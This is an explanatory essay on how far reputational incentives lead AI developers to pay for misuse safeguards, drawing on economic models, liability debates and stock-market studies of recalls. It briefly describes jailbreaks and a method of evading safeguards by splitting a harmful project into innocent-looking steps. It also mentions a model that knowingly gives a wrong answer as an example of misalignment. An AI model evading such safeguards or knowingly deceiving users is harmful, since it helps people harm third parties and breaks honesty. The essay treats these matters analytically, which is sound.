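# How far brand reputation can be relied on to motivate AI misuse safeguards

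## What misuse safeguards cost and how a good name could pay for them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators, spend money to keep people from using those models for fraud, harassment, hacking or weapons. The law requires only part of this spending. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, found that most risk management by developers was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal duties. Developers do some of the rest because their founders and staff often care how their work affects other people. They also have a commercial motive to protect their brand reputation, which is what customers, investors and employees expect of a firm given what they know of its past conduct. A developer that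 becomes known for helping criminals may lose these groups. How much this motive improves safety depends on what the safeguards cost and how reliably a firm would lose more money without them.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, distinguishes misuse from other dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, such as a hacker who wants help attacking critical infrastructure. In a mistake, nobody intends harm. For example, a model that runs a power grid may overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the model knowingly does harm that its developer did not want, as when it gives a confident answer that it knows to be wrong. Real cases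 can combine these categories.

The distinction between errors and misuse matters for reputation because they usually harm different people. When a chatbot invents a legal precedent, the victim is usually the paying customer, who complains and may leave. When a chatbot helps a swindler, the swindler is the paying customer and gets the service he or she wanted, while the loss falls on someone who has no dealings with the developer. This is a third-party harm. How quickly companies fix embarrassing errors is therefore weak evidence of how hard they will work to prevent misuse.

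Misuse also covers very different activities. Bengio and colleagues include scams, blackmail, sexual images made without consent, political manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons.

### What the safeguards cost

A misuse safeguard is anything a developer does to prevent misuse. The main kinds below follow the lists in Shah et al. and Bengio et al., and both papers mention several of the drawbacks.

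| Safeguard | How it works | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline harmful requests and to resist "jailbreaks", prompts that people craft to get around its refusals | Staff and computing during training; some refusals of harmless requests |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | The developer filters the training data or suppresses an ability afterwards | Costly sorting of huge datasets; a model that may serve honest biologists or chemists less well |
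| Filters | Separate programs check requests and answers and block some of them | Extra computing on every conversation; blocked customers |
| Account monitoring | Software and human reviewers look for signs of abuse, and the developer closes accounts | Reviewers' pay; lost accounts, some of them belonging to legitimate researchers |
| Vetted access | Only users whom the developer has checked can reach the riskiest abilities | Staff for the checks; customers who cannot or will not pass them |
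| Security against theft | Few employees can copy the model's parameters | Security staff; more cumbersome work inside the company |
| Delayed, restricted or cancelled release | The developer keeps a model back until it has tested it, or for good | Sales, and perhaps a lead over competitors |

Researchers have measured the burden of filters. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs filters that look for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version added 23.7% to the computing the model needed to answer. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about one conversation in 260. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these burdens limited its practical use. Their newer system screens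 all traffic with a check that needs very little computing and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. It needed less than a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate design, which needed about 50% more than the previous generation. If those ratios carry over, the overhead is now roughly 1%. The filters also take up the developer's staff time. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and none found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

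A company needs only a weak motive to use a safeguard this cheap. But the filter covers a narrow field that few customers have a legitimate reason to ask about. Requests related to fraud and hacking are much more similar to ordinary work, such as writing a persuasive letter or testing a network for security holes, so an equally strict filter there would probably turn away many more paying users.

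Some safeguards need no reputational motive. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts what developers stand to gain from different kinds of safety research into reputation, regulatory compliance and product usefulness. Training a model on human ratings of its answers began as a safety technique. It makes chatbots less likely to offend or to advise on crimes, but it also makes them far more helpful, so a developer would pay for it anyway. By contrast, Delaney and colleagues expected "unlearning", the removal of dangerous knowledge from a finished model, to add nothing to usefulness, except that a less risky model can be used in more places.

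The largest costs probably come from products that a developer delays or never sells. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave an early account of this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They wrote that caution takes money and time, and may mean a product that performs less well or a lucrative one that the company declines to build. The company may also lose the advantages of arriving first, such as patents, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. The three conceded that these advantages might be small in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its market. Bengio and colleagues still list lost market share as a risk for a developer that holds a model back for more testing. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help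 novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards.

Developers face a harder choice with open-weight models, whose parameters they publish so that anyone can run them. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. Real control over misuse therefore requires giving up open publication, along with the users and outside research it attracts.

### From a harm to a safeguard

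A good reputation can cover these costs in several ways. Delaney and colleagues expect a developer known for safety to attract customers and talented staff more easily, and to face less risk of disgrace after a large incident. Economists call the financial loss from such disgrace a reputational penalty. It is the value a firm loses after misconduct, beyond fines, damages and repair costs, because others do less business with it or offer it worse terms. The prospect of that penalty can produce a working safeguard only if six conditions hold.

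1. Somebody finds out that the harm happened (notice).
2. They trace it to a particular model and the firm behind it (attribution).
3. People who deal with the firm mind, even when the victims are strangers (concern).
4. Those people can leave for an acceptable alternative (exit).
5. Managers see this coming early enough to act (foresight).
6. The money goes to safeguards that work and not to ones that only look good (substance).

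Suppose a pupil tries to use a popular photo app to make a fake nude picture of a teacher. If the app produced the picture, the teacher would find out within a day, and the app's logo on it would identify the company. Parents and schools, who pay for the app, would be appalled, and they could switch to any of a dozen others. The company's managers saw this happen to a competitor last year, so they have already ordered a block on such pictures. Any parent or reporter can test the block in a minute, so a sham would soon be exposed. All six conditions hold in this case, and the block is in place before the pupil tries.

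Suppose a swindler has a chatbot polish a letter to pensioners in the name of their bank. The victims and the bank notice that the savings are gone, but no one can tell from the letter which chatbot was used, or whether one was. Without attribution, no developer loses a customer over the fraud, however much its customers would have minded.

All six conditions have to hold at once, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If each held four times in five, independently of the others, all six would hold about one time in four. They are not really independent, since a shocking and well-documented case tends to satisfy several at once, while a quiet fraud fails several. Reputation should therefore protect much better against some kinds of misuse than others.

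Whether people notice a harm and trace it to the responsible firm depends heavily on the type of harm. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace than misuse of models that a developer runs itself. When a developer runs the model, the best evidence is often in its own records, which it may not publish. Blame can also fall on the wrong firm. A business that built a product on someone else's model may take all of it, and Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which the model's supplier then spends too little on safety. Blame may also spread across the whole industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that customers can judge an industry or a firm more easily than an individual product,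 so careless firms can benefit from the good conduct of careful ones.

Concern about misuse is doubtful when the victims are outsiders. Askell and colleagues used facial recognition as their example. Microsoft had warned in 2018 that governments or businesses could use the technology to invade privacy or suppress political speech. A company might want to prevent that and worry about its reputation, yet still find that safeguards cost more than they bring in as long as nobody can hold it liable. Microsoft asked for regulation that would bind every supplier.

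Disgusted customers who want to leave an AI company may find few substitutes, because only a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education. Companies with careful safeguards can also lose customers. An honest user whom a filter wrongly blocks has good reason to try a laxer competitor, and feels the block far more directly than the harm to a stranger that the filter prevented.

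Managers who are too sure of their product fail to foresee problems with it. Askell and colleagues thought such overconfidence likely because even specialists find it hard to measure how dangerous an AI system is. They also noted that a company can lose no more than it has. Beyond that point, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra, so it may give the worst outcomes too little weight.

Substance is perhaps the easiest condition to overlook. Customers and the press attend to measures they can see, such as content filtering, and Delaney and colleagues expected less visible safety work to earn a developer little credit except among experts. They also saw that a company may be tempted to design safety tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass, because the results affect its reputation. Outside testers who want repeat business may do the same. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes the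 outcome as a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones and so discount every seller's claims. One remedy is to back products financially. Some AI vendors already promise to cover customers' losses, and some insurers now write policies on AI products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats such promises as a credible sign of quality, though it is too early to say whether they make developers more careful. They also mainly cover the buyer's own losses, whereas the losses that matter in a case of misuse are usually other people's.

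### Will profit drive safety?

People who work on AI safety disagree about how far this mechanism can motivate safeguards. Some argue that profit will push developers towards safety once incidents become expensive enough, because companies seldom act from ethics alone but do respond to lawsuits, fines, departing staff and nervous investors. They cite cybersecurity, where businesses bought protection as data breaches grew costlier, and firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks grew large by selling it. A developer can also make trustworthiness part of what it sells.

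The precedent applies only in part. A business that buys protection against break-ins is protecting its own data and customers, while a misuse safeguard mostly protects strangers. Lawsuits and fines would also motivate a firm with no reputation to lose, so a developer's reform under legal threat doesn't show whether concern for its reputation would have been enough.

Those who hold the opposing view accept that commercial pressure prevents embarrassment but deny that it prevents the gravest harms. They first made this argument about models that act on their own. Customers pay for a system that appears to do what they want, they argued, and that is easier to build than one that does so reliably under all conditions, so developers work on the faults that show up in today's products. The argument applies at least as well to misuse. A journalist can find out in minutes whether a chatbot will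 provide a bomb recipe. It takes far more effort to find out whether a patient expert could get around the safeguards by splitting a project into innocent-looking steps, a method that Bengio and colleagues report still works at times. Some go further and expect developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, to drop any voluntary safeguard that stands in the way of revenue, because building such models takes so much capital that only firms answerable to profit-seeking investors can do it.

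Askell and colleagues took a position between these two. They accepted that markets reward safety when buyers have accurate information, prefer the safer product and act on that preference, and when the firm expects repeat business. But they thought AI met these conditions badly. Drug companies also gain a great deal from reaching the market quickly, and Askell and colleagues attributed that industry's higher standards to regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces, which together make companies pay for their failures. Reputation is only one part of that mix. Their analysis assumed that companies seek only profit, which they called a worst case and did not believe. Delaney and colleagues also left out company values, partly because they thought growing financial stakes might weaken them.

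The photo app's block on fake nudes would surprise neither side. The two sides disagree about whether smaller incidents will come before grave misuse. Data breaches are frequent, and managers, customers and insurers learn something from each one about what the next will cost. If dangerous uses of AI also begin with small, visible failures, companies that fear for their reputations will have time to add safeguards. If the first clear case is a catastrophe, customers will react too late to prevent it.

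## Economic theory: when a good name is worth protecting

Economists worked out what a good name is worth to a firm decades before anyone sold AI models. They wanted to explain why most sellers keep their promises most of the time, even though buyers often cannot judge a product until after paying for it. A seller could promise high quality, deliver low quality and keep the savings, and a lawsuit over a disappointing hamburger would cost far more than the hamburger. The theory that explains why sellers stay honest can also show how much a profit-seeking developer would spend on a misuse safeguard.

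### The premium that keeps sellers honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market with no courts or anyone else to enforce contracts, where managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers know which firm made what they bought, and they share their experiences at no cost. A firm that cheats one customer therefore loses all of them in the next period.

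Klein and Leffler showed that even these seemingly favorable conditions are not enough for reputation to work. Perfect competition drives the price down to cost. A firm that earns nothing above its costs loses nothing when its customers leave, so it always cheats for the one-time gain. Buyers foresee this and will pay only what the worst product is worth. The better product disappears from the market, even though buyers would gladly have paid enough to cover its cost.

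A price above cost solves the problem. It gives an honest firm a stream of extra profit, which cheating would end. The firm stays honest if that stream is worth more today than the one-time gain:

H ÷ r > G ÷ (1 + r)

Here H is the extra profit from honesty in each period, G is the profit from cheating for a single period, and r is the interest rate. Cheating pays only if G is more than 21 times H at 5% interest, or more than three times H at 50%. A developer that expects to run out of money, or believes that the next two years will decide who wins the market, behaves like a firm facing a very high interest rate.

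Klein and Leffler traced the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals. They also used it to explain why advertising can reassure buyers. A firm that sells up cannot recover what it spent on its brand, so that spending gives it more to lose by cheating. By the same reasoning, a data centre is a weak pledge of good conduct compared with a famous name, because its owner can sell it or rent it out.

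How large must the premium be? Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treated it both as a deterrent to cheating and as the return on a firm's investment in its name. An early version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives a simple formula:

p = c + r × (c − c₀)

Suppose a firm spends $100 a year to serve a customer carefully, the worst service it could sell instead costs $80, and the interest rate is 10%. The price must then be at least $102, a premium of $2 over cost, to make careful service worth maintaining. If customers need five years to notice carelessness, the premium rises to about $12. If they have only one chance in 20 each year of seeing the true quality, it rises to $40. Shapiro named safety features as something buyers may be unable to judge even after purchase. Misuse safeguards are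 probably even harder to judge, because an ordinary customer never tries to get past them.

Shapiro also found that a legal minimum standard lowers the premium needed to sustain reputation. If the law raised the cost of careless service from $80 to $90, carelessness would save half as much and the necessary premium would halve, but customers who wanted the cheapest version could no longer buy it. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, made the general point that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

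In all these models, the firm cheats its own customers, who leave because they were harmed. The theory applies to AI misuse only to the extent that customers, staff or investors would leave because of harm to strangers.

### A yearly test for a safeguard

The same comparison between a cost now and a loss later gives a test for any single safeguard. Let C be the safeguard's yearly cost, including the sales it loses the firm. Let d be how much it reduces the chance of a misuse incident that year. Let a be the chance that people notice an incident and trace it to the firm. Let L be the present value of all the profit the firm then loses because others stop dealing with it.

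If the chance of an incident is p₀ without the safeguard and p₁ with it, the firm's expected loss is p₀ × a × L without it. With it, the expected loss is p₁ × a × L, plus the cost C. A firm that cares only about its average profit should therefore invest if

C ≤ d × a × L

where d is p₀ − p₁. L has a ceiling, since a firm cannot lose more than it is worth.

The test includes all six conditions for reputation to work. Notice and attribution determine a, while concern and exit determine L. Foresight means that managers estimate the numbers well, and substance means that d is real. The test also shows why a firm might be tempted to lower a instead of preventing incidents, for instance by keeping few records of what its users do. Halving the chance that anyone traces an incident to the firm reduces its expected loss exactly as much as halving the chance of the incident.

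A hypothetical developer worth $500 billion is considering two safeguards, each costing $300 million a year. One would prevent a common kind of scandal, such as a wave of fake nude pictures. The other would slightly reduce the chance of a rare catastrophe, such as an attack with an engineered virus.

| | Frequent scandal | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the yearly chance of an incident (d) | 0.5 | 0.001 |
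| Chance of attribution (a) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Loss to the firm (L) | $1 billion | $500 billion, the whole firm |
| Most the firm would pay (d × a × L) | $400 million | $250 million |
| Cost of the safeguard (C) | $300 million | $300 million |
| Decision | Invest | Do not invest |

The firm buys the safeguard against the scandal but not the one against the catastrophe. Yet if the catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, cutting its yearly probability by 0.001 is worth $5 billion a year to society, almost 17 times what the rejected safeguard costs.

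Fairly small changes reverse either decision. The firm would stop preventing the scandal if the chance of attribution fell below 0.6, the safeguard cut the risk by less than 0.375, the loss fell below $750 million, or the cost rose above $400 million. It would start protecting against the catastrophe if the chance of attribution rose to 0.6, the safeguard cut the risk by 0.0012 instead of 0.001, the cost fell to $250 million, or the firm were worth $600 billion. No one can measure the difference between 0.001 and 0.0012 for an event that has never happened, so a manager who is a little too confident in the product will pick the lower number and decide against the safeguard.

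The gap between the safeguard's value to the firm and its value to everyone else is much less sensitive. Even if investigators were certain to trace the catastrophe to the firm, it would pay at most $500 million a year for protection worth $5 billion.

The safeguard's value to the firm also depends on how long customers remember the scandal. The $1 billion loss could represent $100 million of lost profit every year forever, at a 10% interest rate. If customers forgave the firm after three years, the loss would be about $250 million, and the safeguard would be worth $100 million to the firm, a third of its cost. Customers would have to stay away for about 15 years for the safeguard to be worth its cost. If the scandal cost the firm more at the start, the safeguard could be worth its cost even if customers returned sooner.

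A single safeguard can also prevent a scandal and reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a system costing $300 million did both, with the reduction in risk shown in the table, the firm would value it at $650 million and buy it. A team that a developer hires to catch scammers may also notice a customer planning something far worse. Developers are therefore most likely to neglect protection against catastrophe when it needs equipment, expertise or restrictions that do nothing about everyday abuse.

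### Harm that exceeds the firm's means

Lawyers call a person or firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models injurers whose assets are worth less than the harm they could do. When the law makes injurers pay for every accident, these injurers take too little care because they don't pay for all the harm. The developer in the example could do $5 trillion of harm but lose at most $500 billion, so it ignores nine-tenths of the damage even when everyone knows it is to blame.

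This ceiling applies to reputation and liability combined, since a firm already bankrupted by damages has no reputation left to lose. The ceiling is much lower for small developers. A start-up worth $5 billion, facing the same catastrophe and the same odds, would pay only $2.5 million a year for the safeguard. Large groups can also reduce their legal exposure by placing a risky business in a subsidiary with few assets, although the public may still blame the parent.

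*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two remedies: requiring a firm to own a certain amount before it takes up a dangerous activity, and requiring it to carry liability insurance. Either rule can improve decisions about whether to engage in the activity and how carefully, but either can also keep out firms with few assets whose work would have been worth the risk. Insurance encourages care if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. Otherwise, the firm has less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. An insurer of AI developers would therefore need to tell working safeguards from sham ones.

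### How much of a firm is its reputation?

The example generously assumed that a catastrophe would destroy the whole firm. A firm's reputation usually accounts for much less than its whole value. Jovanovic (2021) estimated the share at 8.3% in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*.

The estimate comes from a model in Jovanovic (2020), the working-paper version, in which buyers cannot see how much effort a firm puts into quality, only whether it has had to recall a product. More effort makes a recall less likely, though bad luck can still cause one. After a recall, the firm's price and value drop, then climb steadily until the next one. Jovanovic fitted the model to recalls of transport equipment, such as cars, between 1978 and 2007, and took the size of the penalty from an older finding that a recall cut a firm's market value by about twelve times the recall's direct cost.

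Even a penalty of that size produced far too little effort. Jovanovic estimated welfare at 26% of the level that buyers and sellers could reach if their contracts could specify effort. To close the gap, a government would have to tax each recall at about 60% of an average firm's value and pay firms a subsidy in return.

Both percentages depend on the model's assumptions, including that firms fully compensate customers for defects and that new firms can enter freely. The model also leaves out harm to third parties, so developers would have a weaker incentive to adopt a misuse safeguard than it predicts. If the hypothetical developer lost only 8.3% of its value in the catastrophe, the safeguard would be worth about $21 million a year to it instead of $250 million.

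In the model, a firm's effort rises with what it stands to lose, so a firm with a long clean record is the most careful and one that has just had a recall is the least careful. Jovanovic noted a similar pattern among eBay sellers, who received further complaints sooner after the first. By this reasoning, a developer that has just had a scandal has less of a reputation to protect than before, even if it promises reform. It may still reform for reasons outside the model, such as a threatened lawsuit or new managers.

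### Blame that falls on the whole industry

An incident that no one can trace to a firm may still hurt it, because the public may blame AI developers in general. Klein and Leffler wrote in a footnote that if buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, every firm in the industry loses sales, and that quality declines because the careless firm bears only part of the loss.

Suppose the market has five developers, and an untraced catastrophe would cost each of them $100 billion as customers and governments turned against the technology. The safeguard would then save the developer in the example another $50 million a year (0.001 × 0.5 × $100 billion), bringing the safeguard's total value to $300 million, equal to its cost. Collective reputation thus gives a firm some reason to act even when a catastrophe can't be traced. But by protecting collective reputation, the safeguard saves the five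 developers a total of $250 million a year, and the one that pays for it considers only its own $50 million.

That firm could also do everything right and still lose $100 billion because of a model from one of the other four. It may therefore get more protection for its money by making competitors more careful than by improving its own safeguards. This gives a selfish developer a reason to share safety methods, join an industry body that sets standards, or ask for regulation that binds everyone. But once the public believes that all developers are careless, a careful one gets little credit, and its managers may conclude that care is a waste of money.

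### Few competitors or many

Klein and Leffler's argument implies that fierce competition can weaken reputation as an incentive. Firms that earn almost nothing on each customer have almost nothing to lose if customers leave, so some market power helps. Large firms may also be easier to hold to account because, as Klein and Leffler noted, a buyer is more likely to hear about a firm's failings from friends and family when many people buy from it.

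But customers can punish a firm only if they can switch to a competitor. In a 2002 model by the economist Johannes Hörner, which Jovanovic cites, the threat that customers will leave makes firms choose high effort. A monopolist, which has the most profit to protect, therefore has the least reason to fear losing it.

Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose that a firm has 10 million customers when a scandal breaks.

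| Acceptable alternatives | Yearly profit per customer | Share who leave | Profit lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dozens | $1 | 60% | $6 million |
| A few | $20 | 30% | $60 million |
| None | $40 | 2% | $8 million |

Reputation is strongest in the middle row, where firms earn good profits and customers can still leave. With different figures, the peak could easily be in another row, so the number of developers in a market does not by itself determine how well reputation works there. The difficulty of switching also matters. A person who uses a chatbot to draft letters can change to another in a minute, while a bank that has built its customer service around one model might need months. Even a monopolist can lose staff whose skills other employers want.

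Competition can raise C as well as L, because customers can also leave when a filter wrongly blocks them. Which effect is larger depends on whether customers are quicker to leave over a scandal or over a refusal.

### Suppliers and the businesses that build on them

The blame for an incident may also fall on a business that built its product on another firm's model. Tsoy argues that the supplier may then spend too little on safety. He considers one developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot could give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy assumes that only the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty when this happens, because the developer does not fully control how each agency adapts and uses the model.

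The developer moves first and decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency separately over the fee for access. The agencies may add safety training of their own before they compete for customers.

In this set-up the developer profits from safety only through its fees. Agencies will pay more for a safer model, but bargaining leaves the developer with only part of what they gain. Suppose a safety improvement would cost the developer $60 million and be worth $10 million to each of ten agencies. If the developer can capture half of the agencies' gain, it would earn only $50 million from the improvement and so does not make it, although the eleven firms together would have been $40 million better off. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay more, but each bargains alone. Tsoy therefore finds that the developer may spend less on safety than would be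 best even for the industry's own profits.

The shortfall is not inevitable. An improvement to the AI model benefits every agency that uses it, so the developer has more reason to invest in safety as the number of agencies grows. In a large enough market, the developer may invest so much that the agencies add nothing. Competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but it also shrinks those profits and so weakens the motive to invest. In Tsoy's model, stronger competition can therefore raise or lower total investment in safety, much as in the table above. A legal minimum never lowers that total, provided the rule is not so strict that agencies stop using the AI model or the developer leaves the market.

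Several of Tsoy's assumptions limit how far the results apply to misuse. Tsoy counts refusing to help with misconduct as a form of safety, but assumes that additional safety training never makes a product less useful. That fits a chatbot's errors better than fraud, where a stricter filter turns away honest customers. The main analysis has only one developer, so agencies cannot switch to a safer one. Tsoy also expressly excludes catastrophic risks and covers lesser failures, which become predictably rarer as a developer adds training data. The results therefore apply to the frequent scandal in the earlier example but not to the rare catastrophe.

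### Market forces and lawsuits

The formal models leave open whether real markets punish unsafe products hard enough. Two pairs of American law professors disagreed about this in 2010. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell argued that market forces and safety regulation often make lawsuits by injured customers unnecessary, at least for widely sold products.

Polinsky and Shavell's evidence included steep falls in sales. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after contaminated capsules killed seven people. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Safety can also let a company charge more, as Volvo does for its cars. Polinsky and Shavell expected such reactions to be strongest for products that sell in large numbers, because journalists and regulators watch them and because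 large firms have more to lose. They added that for each dollar victims receive through lawsuits, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs. Studies of cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine had found no measurable gain in safety from liability.

Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that this evidence was thin. They argued that a few dramatic cases do not show how markets usually behave, that the statistical studies were too few and too crude to prove that liability does nothing, and that small aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. They also pointed to interviews in which executives of large firms said liability influenced design more than either regulation or reputation did, though the executives often found it hard to tell what the law required of them.

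Two of their objections matter especially for AI. The first is that much of the harm happens before customers know enough to leave. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them. The second is that reputation may depend on the lawsuits it is supposed to replace, because a lawsuit can uncover what a company knew and the case itself makes news. If the law took away the right to sue, customers might hear less about dangerous products, and market pressure would weaken too. In the yearly test, lawsuits raise *a* as well as adding to what the firm has to pay.

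This second objection seems more damaging to Polinsky and Shavell. They assume that what markets achieve today would survive without liability, but their examples cannot show that it would. The Audi case raises a different doubt. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, but a government study later found that the drivers were at fault. If customers punish a firm whether or not it was careless, the firm has a reason to manage rumours and less reason to take care.

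Tylenol is the closest of these cases to misuse. Goldberg and Zipursky discounted it because a criminal's tampering, not a fault in the product, caused the deaths. That makes it more relevant to AI developers, since it shows that customers may desert a firm over another person's crime. But those customers were afraid of being poisoned themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals has no such fear when a stranger uses it to write fraudulent letters.

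Polinsky and Shavell limited their case against lawsuits to products that hurt the people who buy them. They wrote that a pizza parlour will lose customers if its pizzas make people ill, but probably not if its delivery vehicles hit pedestrians. They considered the argument for liability much stronger when the people at risk are strangers to the firm, because market forces will not make the firm safer in that case. Even when customers are the ones harmed, they expected the market to respond weakly to harms that are small, rare, hard to trace, slow to appear or easy to conceal. Having many users does little to motivate a developer to prevent harms of that kind.

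In theory, markets can punish a firm for harm to strangers, because the yearly test does not require the people who leave to be the people who suffered. Parents may drop an app that other people use to humiliate teachers, and engineers may refuse to work for its maker. How often people act this way, and how much it costs the firm, are empirical questions.

Where they do not, liability to outsiders can supply some of the missing motive. The careless-driver example does not carry over easily to misuse, however, because a criminal causes the harm using the developer's product, and a court may hold the criminal alone responsible. For the largest harms, liability is also limited by the firm's assets, as Shavell identified. A court cannot collect $5 trillion from a firm worth $500 billion. A safety standard that applies before any harm occurs does not depend on what the firm could pay afterwards,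 though someone still has to write a good standard and enforce it.

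## Stock-market studies: whom a firm must harm to be punished

A share price depends on all the profit investors expect the firm to earn. When news of misconduct breaks, the price falls by roughly what investors think the misconduct will cost the firm, including business lost years later. The fall is therefore an estimate of L in the yearly test, made by people who lose money if they get it wrong. Since the 1980s, economists have gathered such estimates for unsafe cars, plane crashes, mis-sold financial products, pollution and data breaches. Some of these cases harmed customers and others harmed strangers, so the results are directly relevant to misuse.

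### From a falling share price to a reputational penalty

An event study compares a share's return around the time of some news with the return investors would have expected without it. For example, a regulator might catch a company worth $10 billion misleading its customers.

1. *Expected return.* Over the past year, the company's shares moved by about 1.2% whenever the whole market moved by 1%. On the day of the news the market falls by 0.5%, so the shares should fall by 0.6%.
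2. *Abnormal return.* They actually fall by 3.6%. The difference, −3.0%, is the part that the market's fall does not explain.
3. *Loss in value.* Three per cent of $10 billion is $300 million.
4. *Reputational penalty.* The company must pay a $40 million fine, $60 million in compensation and $50 million to put things right. That leaves $150 million, or 1.5% of the company's value.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, write the abnormal return as

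abnormal return = R − α − β × Rₘ

where R is the share's return that day and Rₘ the market's. β measures how strongly the share follows the market (1.2 in the example), and α is its average daily drift apart from the market (zero in the example). They estimated both from the 260 trading days before each announcement, then added up the abnormal returns from the day before the news to the day after, in case it leaked or spread slowly.

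A firm's share price can move by a percent or two on a day without any news, so one case proves little. Researchers therefore average over dozens or hundreds of cases. Even then, they calculate the reputational penalty as what remains of the fall in a firm's market value after subtracting other losses, such as the fine, so it includes every error in the other figures. If investors expect a bigger fine than the regulator imposes, the excess looks like lost reputation. The profit a firm gives up when it has to stop a lucrative but forbidden practice also looks like lost reputation.

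Investors may also have expected the news, in which case the fall in share price understates the loss. If they already thought a scandal 40% likely, the price will fall by only 60% of the full loss. The fall can also overstate the loss. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, pointed out that a car recall may lead investors to expect more recalls. The shares can then lose more than this recall costs even if no customer leaves.

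### When customers are at risk

The best-known claim that markets punish unsafe products comes from Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), which examined 116 major recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981. The average abnormal return from the day before the announcement to the day after was −0.81%. Shareholders lost nearly seven times the direct cost of the recall, compared with twelve times in Jovanovic's model. Jarrell and Peltzman concluded that such losses were enough to deter carmakers from producing dangerous cars.

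Two studies from 1988 challenged this. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence that they hurt shareholders. Marcus and Bromiley, in *The Rationale for Regulation*, reported on 119 recalls from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. They too found that shares fell at first, by 0.72% over two days. But the shares rose by an abnormal 0.89% on the fifth and sixth days after the announcement, and by the eighth day the loss had almost disappeared.

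Bromiley and Marcus then repeated the analysis, excluding recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had hinted at during the previous year. In the remaining 91 cases, they found a two-day fall of 0.64% and a rise of 1.11% on the sixth and seventh days. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two samples cover the same carmakers and years. Bromiley and Marcus acknowledged that the rebound might be an anomaly.

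The falls also varied widely between firms. In the 1988 paper, Chrysler's shares fell by an average of 1.09% on the day of a recall and General Motors' by 0.06%. Chrysler came close to bankruptcy during the period. In the 1989 paper, the falls were largest in 1977 and 1978, when the safety regulator was most aggressive. Investors may have worried as much about the regulator and Chrysler's creditors as about disappointed drivers.

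*Market Overreaction to Product Recall Revisited* (Govindaraj, Jaggi and Lin, 2004) found a similar recovery after a far deadlier failure, the Firestone tyres fitted to Ford Explorers. Ford and Bridgestone, Firestone's owner, at first lost much more market value than the recall cost them directly. The losses roughly matched a near-worst-case estimate that included lawsuits, new regulation and lost sales. Both firms regained their value as the actual costs became clearer. Meanwhile, the shares of the major competing tyre and car makers rose significantly, probably because investors expected customers to switch to them. Customers could easily switch, and investors treated the failure as a problem for the two firms rather than the whole industry.

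Whether investors punish a firm also depends on whose fault the harm was. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit*, separated plane crashes for which the airline was to blame from other crashes, and found that the airline's shares fell significantly only in the first group. This is reassuring evidence that blameless firms are not always punished as Audi was, when its sales collapsed over accidents that its drivers had caused. But blame is harder to assign for misuse. Investigators can usually establish whether a pilot or a mechanic made a mistake. When a criminal has used a chatbot, the obvious culprit is the criminal, and an outsider would need to know how good the developer's safeguards were, and how good they could have been, before blaming the developer as well.

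### Customers, investors and strangers

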